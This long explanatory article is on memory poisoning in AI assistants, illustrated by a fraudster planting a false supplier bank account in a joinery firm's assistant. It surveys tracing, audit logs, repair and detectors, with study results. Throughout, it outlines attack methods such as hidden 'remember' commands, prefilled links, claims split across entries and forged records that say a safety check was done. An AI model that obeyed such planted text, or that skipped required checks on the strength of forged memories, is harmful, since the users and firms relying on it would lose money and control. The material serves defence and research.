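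Such limits can be stricter for an assistant than for a person, because an assistant can act only through the tools it has, while a deceived bookkeeper can still phone the bank or use another computer. If the payment software accepts only accounts that the bookkeeper has approved, a deceived assistant can't use it to pay any other account. But the assistant could still give the joiner the false number in an answer.

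Attackers can also test many more versions of an attack on an assistant than on a person. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Even the most resistant model had a 0.5% attack success rate, or one in 200. The competition did not test memory. A fraudster who sent the bookkeeper 200 versions of the same story would soon arouse suspicion, but an attacker can try 200 versions of an injection on a copy of the assistant first. OpenAI uses a similar method for defence. According to The Decoder, the company's automated attacker tries an injection in a simulator, receives a record of the target's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack.

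The assistant may also forget a failed attempt. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* points out that people learn from repeated dealings with others and tend to stop when something feels wrong, but language models don't build defences this way. The impostor on Discord succeeded in the new channel because the agent's earlier suspicion hadn't carried over. Persistent memory could preserve a warning about a suspicious person, but an attacker who can change the memory can also remove the warning.

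### The pairing with the two routes

Examples of both mechanisms exist on both routes:

| | Resembles stored injection | Resembles social engineering |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation route** | MINJA, where one user's requests leave records that mislead the agent when it serves another user | A stranger uses the owner's display name |
| **Content route** | A webpage hides a command to save a memory | An email gives a plausible new account number |

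The pairing therefore fails. MINJA, a conversation attack, is closer to stored cross-site scripting than the supplier's email, because one user's text passes through a shared store and affects another user. The false constitution attack used both routes, since a conversation put the link into memory and the linked document then delivered the instructions.

The comparison with stored injection explains how text can do harm long after it arrives, and the comparison with social engineering explains why the assistant accepted it. Explaining the supplier's email requires both, because the notice is believable enough to store and is still in memory when the bookkeeper makes a request.

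### The defences they suggest

The comparison with stored injection suggests checking text both when the assistant stores it and when it later uses it, because entries in the firm's own memory aren't necessarily trustworthy. It also suggests storing each entry's source with it and keeping entries separate from the developer's instructions. Escaping and parameterised queries don't carry over, because language models have no equivalent of either.

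The comparison with social engineering suggests limiting what a deceived assistant can do and confirming important claims independently. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly disbelieved the email, but they checked its claim by asking that same Discord account. The bookkeeper would make a similar mistake by replying to the supplier's email to ask whether it was genuine, instead of calling a number the firm already had.

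David C recommends that defenders log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and their failed attempts can reveal them. This works better against someone practising on the firm's own assistant than against a fraudster practising on a copy at home, because failures on the copy never appear in the firm's logs.

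## Tracing, auditing and repairing a false memory

Suppose the joinery firm pays the fraudster, and a month later the real timber supplier calls to ask where its money is. The bookkeeper looks in the assistant's memory and finds an entry with the wrong account number. The firm now has to find out which input produced the entry, who wrote that input, and whether anyone with authority to change a supplier's bank details approved it.

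The answers can point to different people. If the joiner pasted the fraudster's email into the chat and asked the assistant to remember the new number, the joiner's message produced the entry, the fraudster wrote the false claim, and the joiner had the authority to update supplier details. An investigator who looked only at the account name in the log might think the joiner invented the number.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, separate a memory entry's origin, such as the user, the assistant or a tool, from its authority, a label for what the assistant may do with the entry. The assistant can treat an *authorised* entry as the user's own fact, decision or instruction. An *attested* entry records what a trusted source asserted, but doesn't show what the user wants. The assistant can use an *unendorsed* entry as background, but can't use it to justify a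 protected action without the user's approval.

A source's authority also depends on how its information is used. A calendar can show that a time slot is free, but not that the user intends to book it. An email from the supplier's real address may be good evidence that the supplier has changed banks, but the decision to pay the new account is still the firm's.

### How summaries and merges erase the answers

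Zhan and colleagues tested whether models keep this information when they write to memory. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories from customer-service tasks. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it in only one of them. In the other, it comes only from a source without the necessary authority, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. They ran seven sets of memory-writing instructions, several adapted from real systems such as Mem0 and Letta, on seven models.

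In 48 of the 49 combinations, some entries implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided this only by storing none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models stored 26.0% of the unauthorised claims. They overstated the authority of about 68% of the claims they stored, or 17.8% of the total.

When the model had to store the claim, it overstated the claim's authority in 55.8% of cases. Adding instructions to preserve who had spoken, how certain they were and whether the user had endorsed the claim reduced that to 9.9%.

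Summaries can also remove doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave a tentative remark to Mem0 and to LangMem, another memory product. Both rewrote it as a confident fact every time, while a store that kept the original words never did. In one example, "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" became a record that Alice had administrator access. Kwon points out that a developer auditing the memory could not tell that the record began as hearsay.

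The same thing happened without an attack. In four test sessions, someone mentioned Alice's access while she still had it, and she lost it later, outside any session that either memory product processed. Both products kept the old fact in all four cases without marking it as out of date. A false entry stated confidently is therefore weak evidence that someone planted it.

Merging can instead make a trustworthy entry look suspect. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, simulated a back-office assistant over 60 sessions and had the software merge entries about the same topic every five sessions. In one version, a merged entry listed all its sources but took the lowest trust level among them. An account number the user had stated became "untrusted" once it was merged with a note from an outside document. With no attacker present, Claude Sonnet 5.5 asked the user for a detail 130 times, and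 in 55 of those cases the user had already supplied it. Merging trusted and untrusted entries separately removed the problem.

If a merged entry lists both the bookkeeper and an email as sources, an investigator can't tell from it which one supplied the number. Confirmation can also hide where a value came from. In the stricter version of Motwani's design, when the user approves a value from an outside document, the software stores it again as the user's own statement. If the bookkeeper approved the fraudster's number in a hurry, the new entry would correctly show who authorised it, but the firm would need the older record to find the email.

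### Five ways the number could have arrived

Suppose the entry contains only the supplier's name and the false number. The firm has the chat history, the mailbox and a list of the pages the assistant opened. What the firm can learn from these records depends on how the number reached the assistant.

| How the number arrived | What a typical log holds | What the log can't show | Who might get the blame wrongly |
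|---|---|---|---|
| The joiner misheard the supplier | Account, time and message | Whether the joiner made a mistake, believed a fraudster or lied | The joiner, as a fraudster |
| A colleague typed it on a shared account | Account, time and message, perhaps the device | Which person was typing | Whoever's name is on the account |
| A prefilled link put it in the message box | Account and message, perhaps the link's address and a record of the click | Whether the user read the prompt, and who wrote it | The person who clicked |
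| The assistant read it in an email | Sender's address and a copy of the email, unless someone deleted it | Who was really using that address | The supplier |
| The assistant read it on a webpage that has since changed | Page address and time of the visit | What the page contained that day, unless the software saved a copy | The website's owner, or the model for making up the number |

If a false memory came from conversation, an investigator can usually identify the person who said it, but their intent is unclear. The joiner's honest mistake would produce the same row in the log as a deliberate lie. A false memory that came from content may be traceable to an address, but often not to an author. A fraudster can forge the supplier's address or break into its real mailbox, and the false number on a webpage might be in a comment that the site's owner never saw.

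In the chat history, a prompt from a prefilled link looks like one the user typed, so the firm needs a second log to identify it. Microsoft has published searches that check emails and Teams messages for links whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". For companies that use its link-checking feature, another search shows who clicked. As published, the searches cover one week, but an investigator can extend them to 30 days. At the joinery firm, the supplier calls about seven weeks after the assistant stored the entry, so these searches would no longer reach the click. They would also miss a prompt that gave only an account number and none of the listed words.

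The firm could look for an archived copy of the changed webpage, but the assistant may have seen a different version. The best evidence is the text that the model received. If the software saves only the page's address, the firm cannot tell whether the page contained the false number or the model misread the real one.

### What users can see in four products

The bookkeeper's first source of evidence is the assistant's own memory settings. The makers' help pages describe different views of what each product remembers.

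| Product | List of entries | Signs that it saved or used a memory | What is harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A memory summary, or a list of saved memories in the older system | Sources below a response, which can include a past chat, saved memory, file or email | Details that the summary leaves out |
| Claude | Topics that the user can read, edit and delete | Notices when it saves sensitive topics, and links to past chats it refers to | Which chat produced a stored topic |
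| Gemini | Saved information that the user can view, edit and delete | A "Your saved info" label below a response | What it draws from past chats and connected apps |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories that the user can view and delete | A "Memory updated" notice when the user asks it to remember something | What it infers from past chats |

ChatGPT's sources could help the bookkeeper most directly, because they can show that a particular email or saved memory contributed to a draft. But OpenAI warns that they may not show every factor that shaped a response. The memory summary is only a high-level view. On some plans, saved memories have a version history, which could help the firm work out when the false number first appeared.

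Claude's list is more complete. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, everything Claude remembers appears under topics in the settings. When Claude refers to earlier conversations, it links to them, but the page doesn't describe a link from each topic to the chat that produced it. According to the same page, Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory, even when the user asks. That should keep the supplier's false account number out, but Claude might still save a note to use the bank details in the supplier's latest email.

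Gemini's label is useful but unreliable. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label usually appears when Gemini uses saved information, and may occasionally appear by mistake. For connected apps such as Gmail, Google says only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used.

Copilot changes its list of memories without the user's involvement. It automatically saves key information from chats and can make inferences from previous conversations. Microsoft says it also merges related memories and updates outdated ones, so an entry that the bookkeeper finds today may combine remarks from several chats.

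Users can roughly test whether memory caused an error by asking the same question without it. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an unpersonalised option, and Google is gradually releasing a similar setting for individual Gemini chats. If the false number disappears, memory probably supplied it, although the test doesn't identify which entry. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The answer may reveal a source worth checking, but it is generated by the same model and isn't a record of what the assistant retrieved.

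Users can also destroy evidence by deleting old chats. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after its chat is deleted, so a bookkeeper who clears old chats could keep the false number in memory but lose the only record of how it got there. In Gemini, deleting a chat also deletes its activity record and any documents created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

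### Memory files and company logs

An agent's memory is easier to inspect if it is kept in plain text files. The bookkeeper can open the files and search for the account number. If the firm also uses version control, which saves every change to the files, the bookkeeper can see when the number appeared and what it replaced. The history would probably list the agent as the author, so the firm would still have to match the time of the change to a particular email or chat.

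Developers who build their own assistants have to supply this history themselves. With Anthropic's memory tool, for example, the application's developer decides whether to log each write and keep old versions. To be useful in an investigation, the log should also identify the session and the text the model had just read.

Company audit logs may not cover memory entries in this detail. For Team and Enterprise customers, Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not members' edits to their own memories. Owners can't view those memories in the settings, though the organisation's data exports include them. Turning memory off for the organisation permanently deletes every member's entries, so an owner who discovers the fraud should export the data first.

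In Microsoft's product, administrators can also control memory for their whole organisation. Memory is on by default, and users can't turn it back on if an administrator disables it. Disabling memory limits future writes but doesn't reveal where an existing entry came from.

### Records that stay with the entry

Dash and colleagues observe that current systems have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. Partly for this reason, researchers have designed better provenance records. For the supplier's false number, a good record would include the passage that contained it, the address and claimed author of the source, the session in which the assistant stored it, and every later change to the entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, also lists whether the entry conflicts with others and whether it later influenced an important decision.

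The software should keep this record outside the entry's text. Otherwise, the fraudster could write "confirmed by the bookkeeper" in the email, and the model might copy those words into memory. In Kwon's tests, a forged attribution to a "system of record" persuaded agents just as well as a bare assertion. Xu and colleagues therefore let the model include readable notes about sources but treat the platform's metadata as the authority.

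The record also has to last beyond the session. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested the tracking system Fides on 110 pairs of sessions, and in 101 of them a document's trust label was gone by the second session. Storing the label in the database entry largely solved the problem.

A further risk is that someone changes the record after the fraud. Tamper-evident logs make such changes visible by linking each row to the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, uses this calculation:

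hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the information in row n, H is SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a short, effectively unique code called a hash, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous row's hash. If someone edits row 5, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. If they recalculate that hash, row 6's hash no longer matches, so they would have to recalculate every hash to the end of the log.

An administrator who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate the code in every row. To catch this, the firm has to store a copy of the latest code where the administrator can't change it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) also uses a secret key, so that an attacker who gets into the log can't calculate valid codes.

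These logs protect the entries they contain, but those entries may be false or incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches its log. If a program bypasses the recorder and changes a memory file directly, the log will pass every check but still lack the change.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* checks memory entries about the agent's own actions against a separate log of what the agent actually did. If a false entry states that the agent has already completed a required safety step, the software looks for that step in the log and ignores the claim if it isn't there. At the joinery firm, this could expose a false note that a confirmation call had taken place, provided such calls go through software that logs them, but it wouldn't show whether the account number was correct.

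### Finding the entry that caused the harm

If the joinery firm kept regular copies of the memory store, the simplest method is to compare them. *MemoryDojo* compares the store before and after the session that contains the attack, including both new entries and older ones that the system rewrote. The firm doesn't know which session to check, but it could look for the earliest copy that contains the false number and then read the emails and chats from the preceding day.

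Without such copies, an auditor can work backwards from the harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, remove one retrieved entry at a time, repeat the request and see whether the harm disappears. They measure the influence of an entry, m, as:

influence(m) = h(original response) − h(response without m)

The harm score, h, is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If a single entry caused the payment to the fraudster, removing it lowers h from 1 to 0, so the entry's influence is 1 − 0 = 1.

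But suppose the assistant also recorded its April draft, including the false number. Removing either entry leaves the other, so the harm remains and each entry gets an influence score of 1 − 1 = 0, as if it had no effect. Partly for this reason, Tan and colleagues also measure how strongly an entry contradicts others on similar subjects. Their final score gives influence a weight of 0.6 and contradiction a weight of 0.4.

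They tested the method on question-answering and shopping agents whose memories had been poisoned with MINJA. Between 15% and 20% of the entries were false. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after they deleted the highest-scoring entries.

| Agent and model | Before the audit | After, influence only | After, contradiction only | After, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
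| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of entries at random hardly helped, so the scores did identify the right ones. But the result is sensitive to the weights. For questions with GPT-4o, the attack still succeeded 34% of the time when the weight on influence was lowered from 0.6 to 0.4, and 29% of the time when it was raised to 0.8. An auditor of a real assistant wouldn't know in advance which weights would work.

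The method also fails when false entries become common. When 20% of the question-answering agent's entries were false, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time after the audit. At 25%, it still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time. Tan and colleagues suggest that the false entries then support one another and look like an alternative truth. For the joinery firm, the share of false entries among those about the timber supplier may matter more than their share of the whole store. If the assistant deleted the true number and made two copies of the false one, no entry would be left to contradict them.

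Auditors who don't check memory may blame the model for harm that memory caused. Ahad and colleagues describe a company whose agents keep putting customer identifiers in reports to the board. The company retrains the model, but the problem returns because its cause is a false policy document in the agents' shared memory. Ahad and colleagues also tested an existing method that diagnoses failures from logs on 64 cases in which memory had caused the harm, and it attributed the harm to the model every time.

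They also prove that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same session logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. The firm therefore needs evidence beyond the agent's behaviour, such as a list of the entries retrieved for each response or the results of running the task without those entries. Their counterfactual test identified the responsible entry with 87.5% accuracy and raised no false alarms. A method that examined only the content of entries failed to find the responsible entry in any of the 25 scenarios.

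A trace also has to be narrow enough to act on. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which traces errors to individual characters in retrieved documents, argues that highlighting large blocks of text makes a trace hard to trust and act on. If a trace identifies only a page of supplier notes, the firm still has to check every line or delete good information along with the bad.

### Deleting one entry and rolling back

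Deleting the entry the firm found may not remove every copy of the false number. The assistant may have copied the number into records of later work, and some memory systems store a single item in several places. Chen and colleagues followed one harmful rule through four systems. OpenClaw wrote it as a line in a text file. Mem0 stored it as a database row, with a list of numbers used for searching by meaning. A version of Mem0 that links related information also created rows for the names and topics in the rule. A-MEM added keywords, tags and links to other notes, and saved the result in both a file and a search database.

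If the fraudster's email is still in the inbox, the assistant may also read it again and save the number again. To remove a memory completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete both the saved entry and the chat where it first appeared, and check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to use the information.

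For the joinery firm, a full repair would have to cover all of these:

| What may remain | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Linked entries and search records | Delete them with the original entry |
| Summaries and records of later payments | Correct the number, or mark the record as false |
| Procedures the assistant has learned | Restore any missing step, such as the confirmation call |
| The email or chat that contained the number | Remove it or prevent the assistant from reading it again |
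| A gap where the true number used to be | Enter the true number from a trusted record |
| Payee lists, sent emails and other assistants | Correct them separately |

Asking the assistant to clean up its own memory is risky. Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their memory without identifying the harmful entry. The agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they both did this and kept every required honest memory in only 56.1%. Success depended heavily on the surrounding software. With A-MEM as the memory system, agents met both conditions in 88% to 93% of cases on OpenClaw, depending on the model, but in only 21% to 49% on HERMES. A bookkeeper who named the false number in the request would probably get a better result.

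Source labels make repair more reliable by identifying everything that came from one source. At the end of each simulation, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a false item. When the agent's notes didn't show their sources, 67% to 93% of the false items that the models had saved stayed in memory. With source labels, none remained. But the labels covered whole sessions, so withdrawing the fraudster's email could also delete a genuine delivery date that the assistant noted in the same session. Motwani didn't measure how often this happened.

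The alternative is a rollback, which restores the whole store from a copy made before the false entry arrived. Tan and colleagues recommend considering this when there are too many false entries to remove individually. A rollback also recovers a true account number that the assistant had deleted. But the firm loses every legitimate note made since that date, and has to add the useful ones back without also restoring copies of the false number. If the firm restores too recent a copy, the poisoned entry comes back. A rollback also can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

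The firm should keep a copy of the memory store for the investigation before deleting anything. *MutMem-V2* (2026), a system that signs changes to an agent's memory, keeps a suspicious item along with signed evidence about it. The item's classification can be reversed if the supposedly false account number turns out to be genuine.

### The privacy cost of keeping every source

To answer all three questions about any entry, the firm would have to keep everything the assistant read before writing it. That would include customers' addresses, messages between staff and emails from people who never agreed to be included in an AI system's audit trail. A break-in would therefore expose much more than the assistant's own notes.

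Keeping hashes instead of the sources reduces the risk, but the firm can learn less from them. With a hash, the firm could confirm that an email in its mailbox is exactly the one the assistant read. For the webpage, a hash could show that the text had changed but not what it used to be. Hashes don't always hide the original, either. If an account number has eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find a match.

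Encryption lets a system keep the sources while limiting who can read them. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event by default and can disclose events individually. The firm could give its bank the email with the false account number without opening the rest of the archive. But even a log without contents can be sensitive. *MutMem-V2* excludes its signed records from the published evidence because they may contain information about identity and storage.

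Old contents can be deleted from a tamper-evident log without breaking it. When the retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents but keeps the rows and their hashes, so an auditor can still check that nobody has altered the sequence. The firm could prove that the assistant made a decision on a certain date, but could no longer read the text behind it. With a 30-day retention period, the fraudster's email would be gone almost three weeks before the timber supplier called about its missing payment.

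## Detecting a poisoned memory

The joinery firm can catch the fraudster's account number before any money leaves by screening the email when it arrives, checking the entry while it is in memory, or noticing something wrong when the assistant drafts the payment. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups published defences similarly, by whether they act before the assistant stores information, when it retrieves that information, or just before the information affects a decision.

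### Screening the incoming text

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on attacks from MPBench, which also contains 2,997 honest examples for measuring false alarms. Only one of the detectors, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as a guard. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
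|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

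PromptArmor did best, but its overall detection rate depends on the mix of attacks. It caught 42.50% of weak-signal attacks, such as a plain false fact or a fraudster's ordinary notice of new bank details. It caught twice that share of strong-signal attacks, such as a command to remember something. DataFilter was useless for detecting attacks because it flagged honest text more than twice as often as attacks.

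Retraining the detectors had mixed results. It cut CommandSans' false alarms from 45% to under 9%, and PIGuard caught more than twice as many weak-signal attacks afterwards. But PIGuard also raised 16 times as many false alarms, and PromptArmor got worse on both measures. Dash and colleagues are a little more negative, concluding that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, because weak-signal text looks like legitimate content however the detector is trained.

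Xie and colleagues found much lower rates. They ran four freely available detectors on both the session in which the attack arrives and the later session in which it takes effect.

| Detector | Caught on arrival | Caught in the later session |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

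The later figures count only attacks that the agent had stored and then retrieved into the model's context. PIGuard's rise from 14.8% to 36.2% therefore doesn't show that an attack is easier to spot the second time. The figures for arrival are all multiples of 1/27, so they may come from as few as 27 different attack texts.

### A scanner and a probe

Pulipaka and colleagues got far better results by using general-purpose language models only to scan each document before the assistant reads it. The scanning model reports whether the document contains injected instructions and quotes where they begin and end. In their tests, the researchers put one attack at a random point in each document, using 20 templates. Half of the templates were about memory, and half were older, general-purpose injections.

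The best of five open-weight models, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the attacked documents. The weakest, Gemma-4-E2B, flagged between 67.5% and 85.5%, depending on the set of documents. None of the five raised a false alarm. Quoting the attack's boundaries lets the software cut it out and keep the rest, so the joinery firm wouldn't lose the delivery dates in the same email. Gemma-4-26B located the attack in at least 95% of cases, while Gemma-4-E2B did so in fewer than half.

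The same researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that work on the numbers a model computes while processing a text rather than on the text itself. They trained them for six open-weight models on only 125 documents, in versions with and without an attack. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen attacked document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes that used a single layer of the model scored between 0.93 and 0.99, and the attack's position in the document hardly mattered.

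A probe trained on one model failed on another, scoring 0.48 to 0.54. When the researchers first rotated one model's internal numbers to line up with the other's, the score rose to between 0.74 and 0.85. The same type of probe scored about as well, 0.77 to 0.88, when trained directly on the target model. The rotation requires example data from both models, so the probe can't be used on a new model without first collecting data from it. Running a probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the joinery firm won't have if it uses a commercial assistant.

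The probes also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which never stored a false memory in these tests, so they evidently detect that a document contains an attack rather than that the model is about to obey it. That makes them more useful for screening. But the clean documents contained no injected text of any kind, so the scores don't show that a probe could tell a forged bank notice from a real one.

### Why the rates differ so much

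These detection rates range from 0% to almost 100%, and they can all be accurate because the studies used different attacks. PIGuard caught 38.33% of attacks in one study and 14.8% in another, though the detector was the same except possibly for its version. The scanner was tested on the easiest attacks, since every template contained instructions of a known type. Pulipaka and colleagues did not report testing the scanner on the optimised template from their own attack.

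*MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that looks for anomalies among stored entries. Its AUROC was 0.914 against MINJA, the attack that builds up false records through a series of ordinary-looking requests, but it caught only 40% of those attacks at the threshold the researchers used. Against *InjecMEM*, it caught 20%. AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a working detector has to use one, and a strict threshold that avoids false alarms lets more attacks through. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 might therefore also miss many attacks in practice.

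### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the firm uses PromptArmor as published. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and PromptArmor catches about 68 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest inputs, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 68 of the 1,067 alarms, about 6%, are real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

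Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Applied to the detectors from MPBench, still with one attack in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Detector | Real alarms, as published | Real alarms, after retraining or adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| CommandSans | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| PromptArmor | 6.3% | 2.3% |

PIGuard catches far fewer attacks than PromptArmor, but its alarms are more often real. Retraining reversed that advantage. These differences are less certain than they look, because nearly all the rates in the test are multiples of 1/300, which suggests samples of about 300. PIGuard's 0.33% false-alarm rate would then be a single false alarm, and a second would have cut the 10.4% to about 5%.

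Whether 6% is good enough depends on how much text there is to screen. If the joinery firm got 1,000 emails a month, PromptArmor would raise about ten false alarms, few enough for the bookkeeper to check. A company that screens 100 million documents a day would get about a million false alarms a day. Attacks may also be much rarer than one in 1,000. At one in 100,000, only about one PromptArmor alarm in 1,500 would be real.

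### Checking stored entries

Judging entries one at a time is unreliable because a harmful entry often looks harmless. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors built on advanced language models missed 66% of poisoned entries. It gives the example of a note to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which is usually sensible advice but is harmful when the email is a phishing attempt.

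Trust scores have the same problem. Sunil and colleagues scored health-record entries on several signals and stored or retrieved only those above a threshold. A high threshold could block every entry, and a low one missed the subtler attacks.

A check can also compare a new entry with what is already known. In the benchmark *MemPoison*, Gao and colleagues tested several defences, including a consistency check that runs before the agent stores an entry. Each figure is the share of later answers that matched the attacker's aim.

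| Defence | One openly harmful entry | Claim split across entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Judgment by a language model | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Several defences combined | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated the openly harmful entries but let through many more of the others. A split claim might reach the joinery firm as three notes. The first records that the timber supplier has opened a second account, the second that it prefers this account for monthly orders, and the third gives the account number. None of the notes contains an instruction to change anything, and they cause harm only when the assistant retrieves them together.

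Accuracy on clean tasks stayed above 93% with every defence in the table. A filter that looks for improbable sequences of words did much worse, cutting clean accuracy from 94.40% to 61.28% while still letting 58.64% of attacks succeed.

Summarising hides an attack from checks of this kind. *MemLineage* points out that when an assistant summarises hostile material, the model really did write the summary, and nothing in its content distinguishes it from any other. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, the information recorded about entries, even when the content looks normal. Six notes about one supplier arriving within an hour would be suspicious however plausible each was, but a single false note would leave no such pattern.

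### Comparing memories in the later session

The assistant read the hostile email in an earlier session, long before the bookkeeper asks for the month's payments. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that a monitor that sees one session at a time will struggle to detect such an attack, because it looks like a normal write in one session and a normal read in another, and neither session contains evidence of both the write and the read. The harmful session may also finish its task with nothing visibly wrong.

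Wei and colleagues try to get around this by comparing the retrieved memories with one another. Their defence, A-MemGuard, works in four steps:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request.
2. For each memory separately, the model works out what that memory implies for the request. The software reduces this reasoning to a short chain of linked steps.
3. The software scores how far each chain departs from the rest, and drops any memory whose score is above a threshold.
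4. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with past lessons and revises the plan if they are similar.

The rule for keeping a memory, mᵢ, is:

S(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ

where ρᵢ is the chain of reasoning from that memory, P is the set of all the chains, S measures the departure and τ is the threshold.

Suppose the joinery firm's assistant retrieves six records of payments to the supplier's true account and one false record of a payment to the fraudster's account. Six chains lead to the supplier's account and the seventh leads to the fraudster's, so the software drops the seventh.

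Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by over 95%. The biggest reduction, over 97%, was for a health-record agent when attackers could write to the memory store. But the reduction was only "more than 60%" when attackers had to trick the agent into storing the false entry, as they do on both routes described here.

The method depends on having enough honest memories to compare. *MemForm* (2026) adapted it for its benchmark and skipped the check when there was only one record, because the comparison was then undefined. A supplier who joined last week and has only one record would therefore get no protection. Torres and colleagues argue that the method can't apply to memories that store plain facts, because these have no reasoning paths to compare. It would therefore suit records of past payments better than a note of an account number.

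A-MemGuard might also mistake a legitimate change for an attack. If the supplier really moves to a new bank, the first record with the new account number will disagree with the rest. A-MemGuard might drop that record, and the assistant would then keep sending the firm's money to a closed account.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows that the software accepts whatever most records support can try to add enough forged records to outnumber the genuine ones. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* with forged records of an agent's own past decisions. According to the first records, the agent has already completed a safety check and needn't repeat it. Later forgeries cite these records as precedent. The wording avoids anything a keyword filter would catch, and as the forgeries accumulate, the false claim becomes the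 consensus.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials. It also defeated both a keyword filter and A-MemGuard. In the test, the attacker could write to the memory store repeatedly, for example through a compromised plugin, which makes them stronger than a fraudster who sends one email.

The researchers then built a detector, SENTINEL, which runs quick checks for keywords, sources and suspicious patterns, then scores each entry's structure for five signs of forgery. The source check failed on its own because the attacker had labelled the forgeries as the agent's work. The structural check caught them and cut the attack's success rate to as low as 0%. It uses simple rules and takes under a millisecond per entry.

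SENTINEL raised no false alarms on 326 honest records, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. At that rate, if one entry in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in ten would be real, even if SENTINEL caught every attack. Karamchandani and colleagues leave testing against a fully adaptive attacker, who knows how SENTINEL works, for future research. They designed SENTINEL to beat their own attack, which they had designed to beat older defences, so SENTINEL's success is weak evidence of how it would perform against the next attacker. The same caution applies to the scanner and to the detectors tested on MPBench, where the attacks came from templates that nobody had tuned to evade them.

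### What each route gives a detector to work with

"Remember this" is suspicious on a webpage but normal from a user, so wording gives a detector little help in catching poisoning through conversation. MPBench's detection rates don't apply to such poisoning because they cover only outside content.

That leaves identity, contradiction and unusual patterns of use. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) distinguishes two ways that false information enters memory shared by several agents. A malicious agent may write it to the store, in which case the signs are an abnormal number of writes and content that contradicts established facts. An agent may also take it in from a webpage or tool, and detecting this requires a record of the source.

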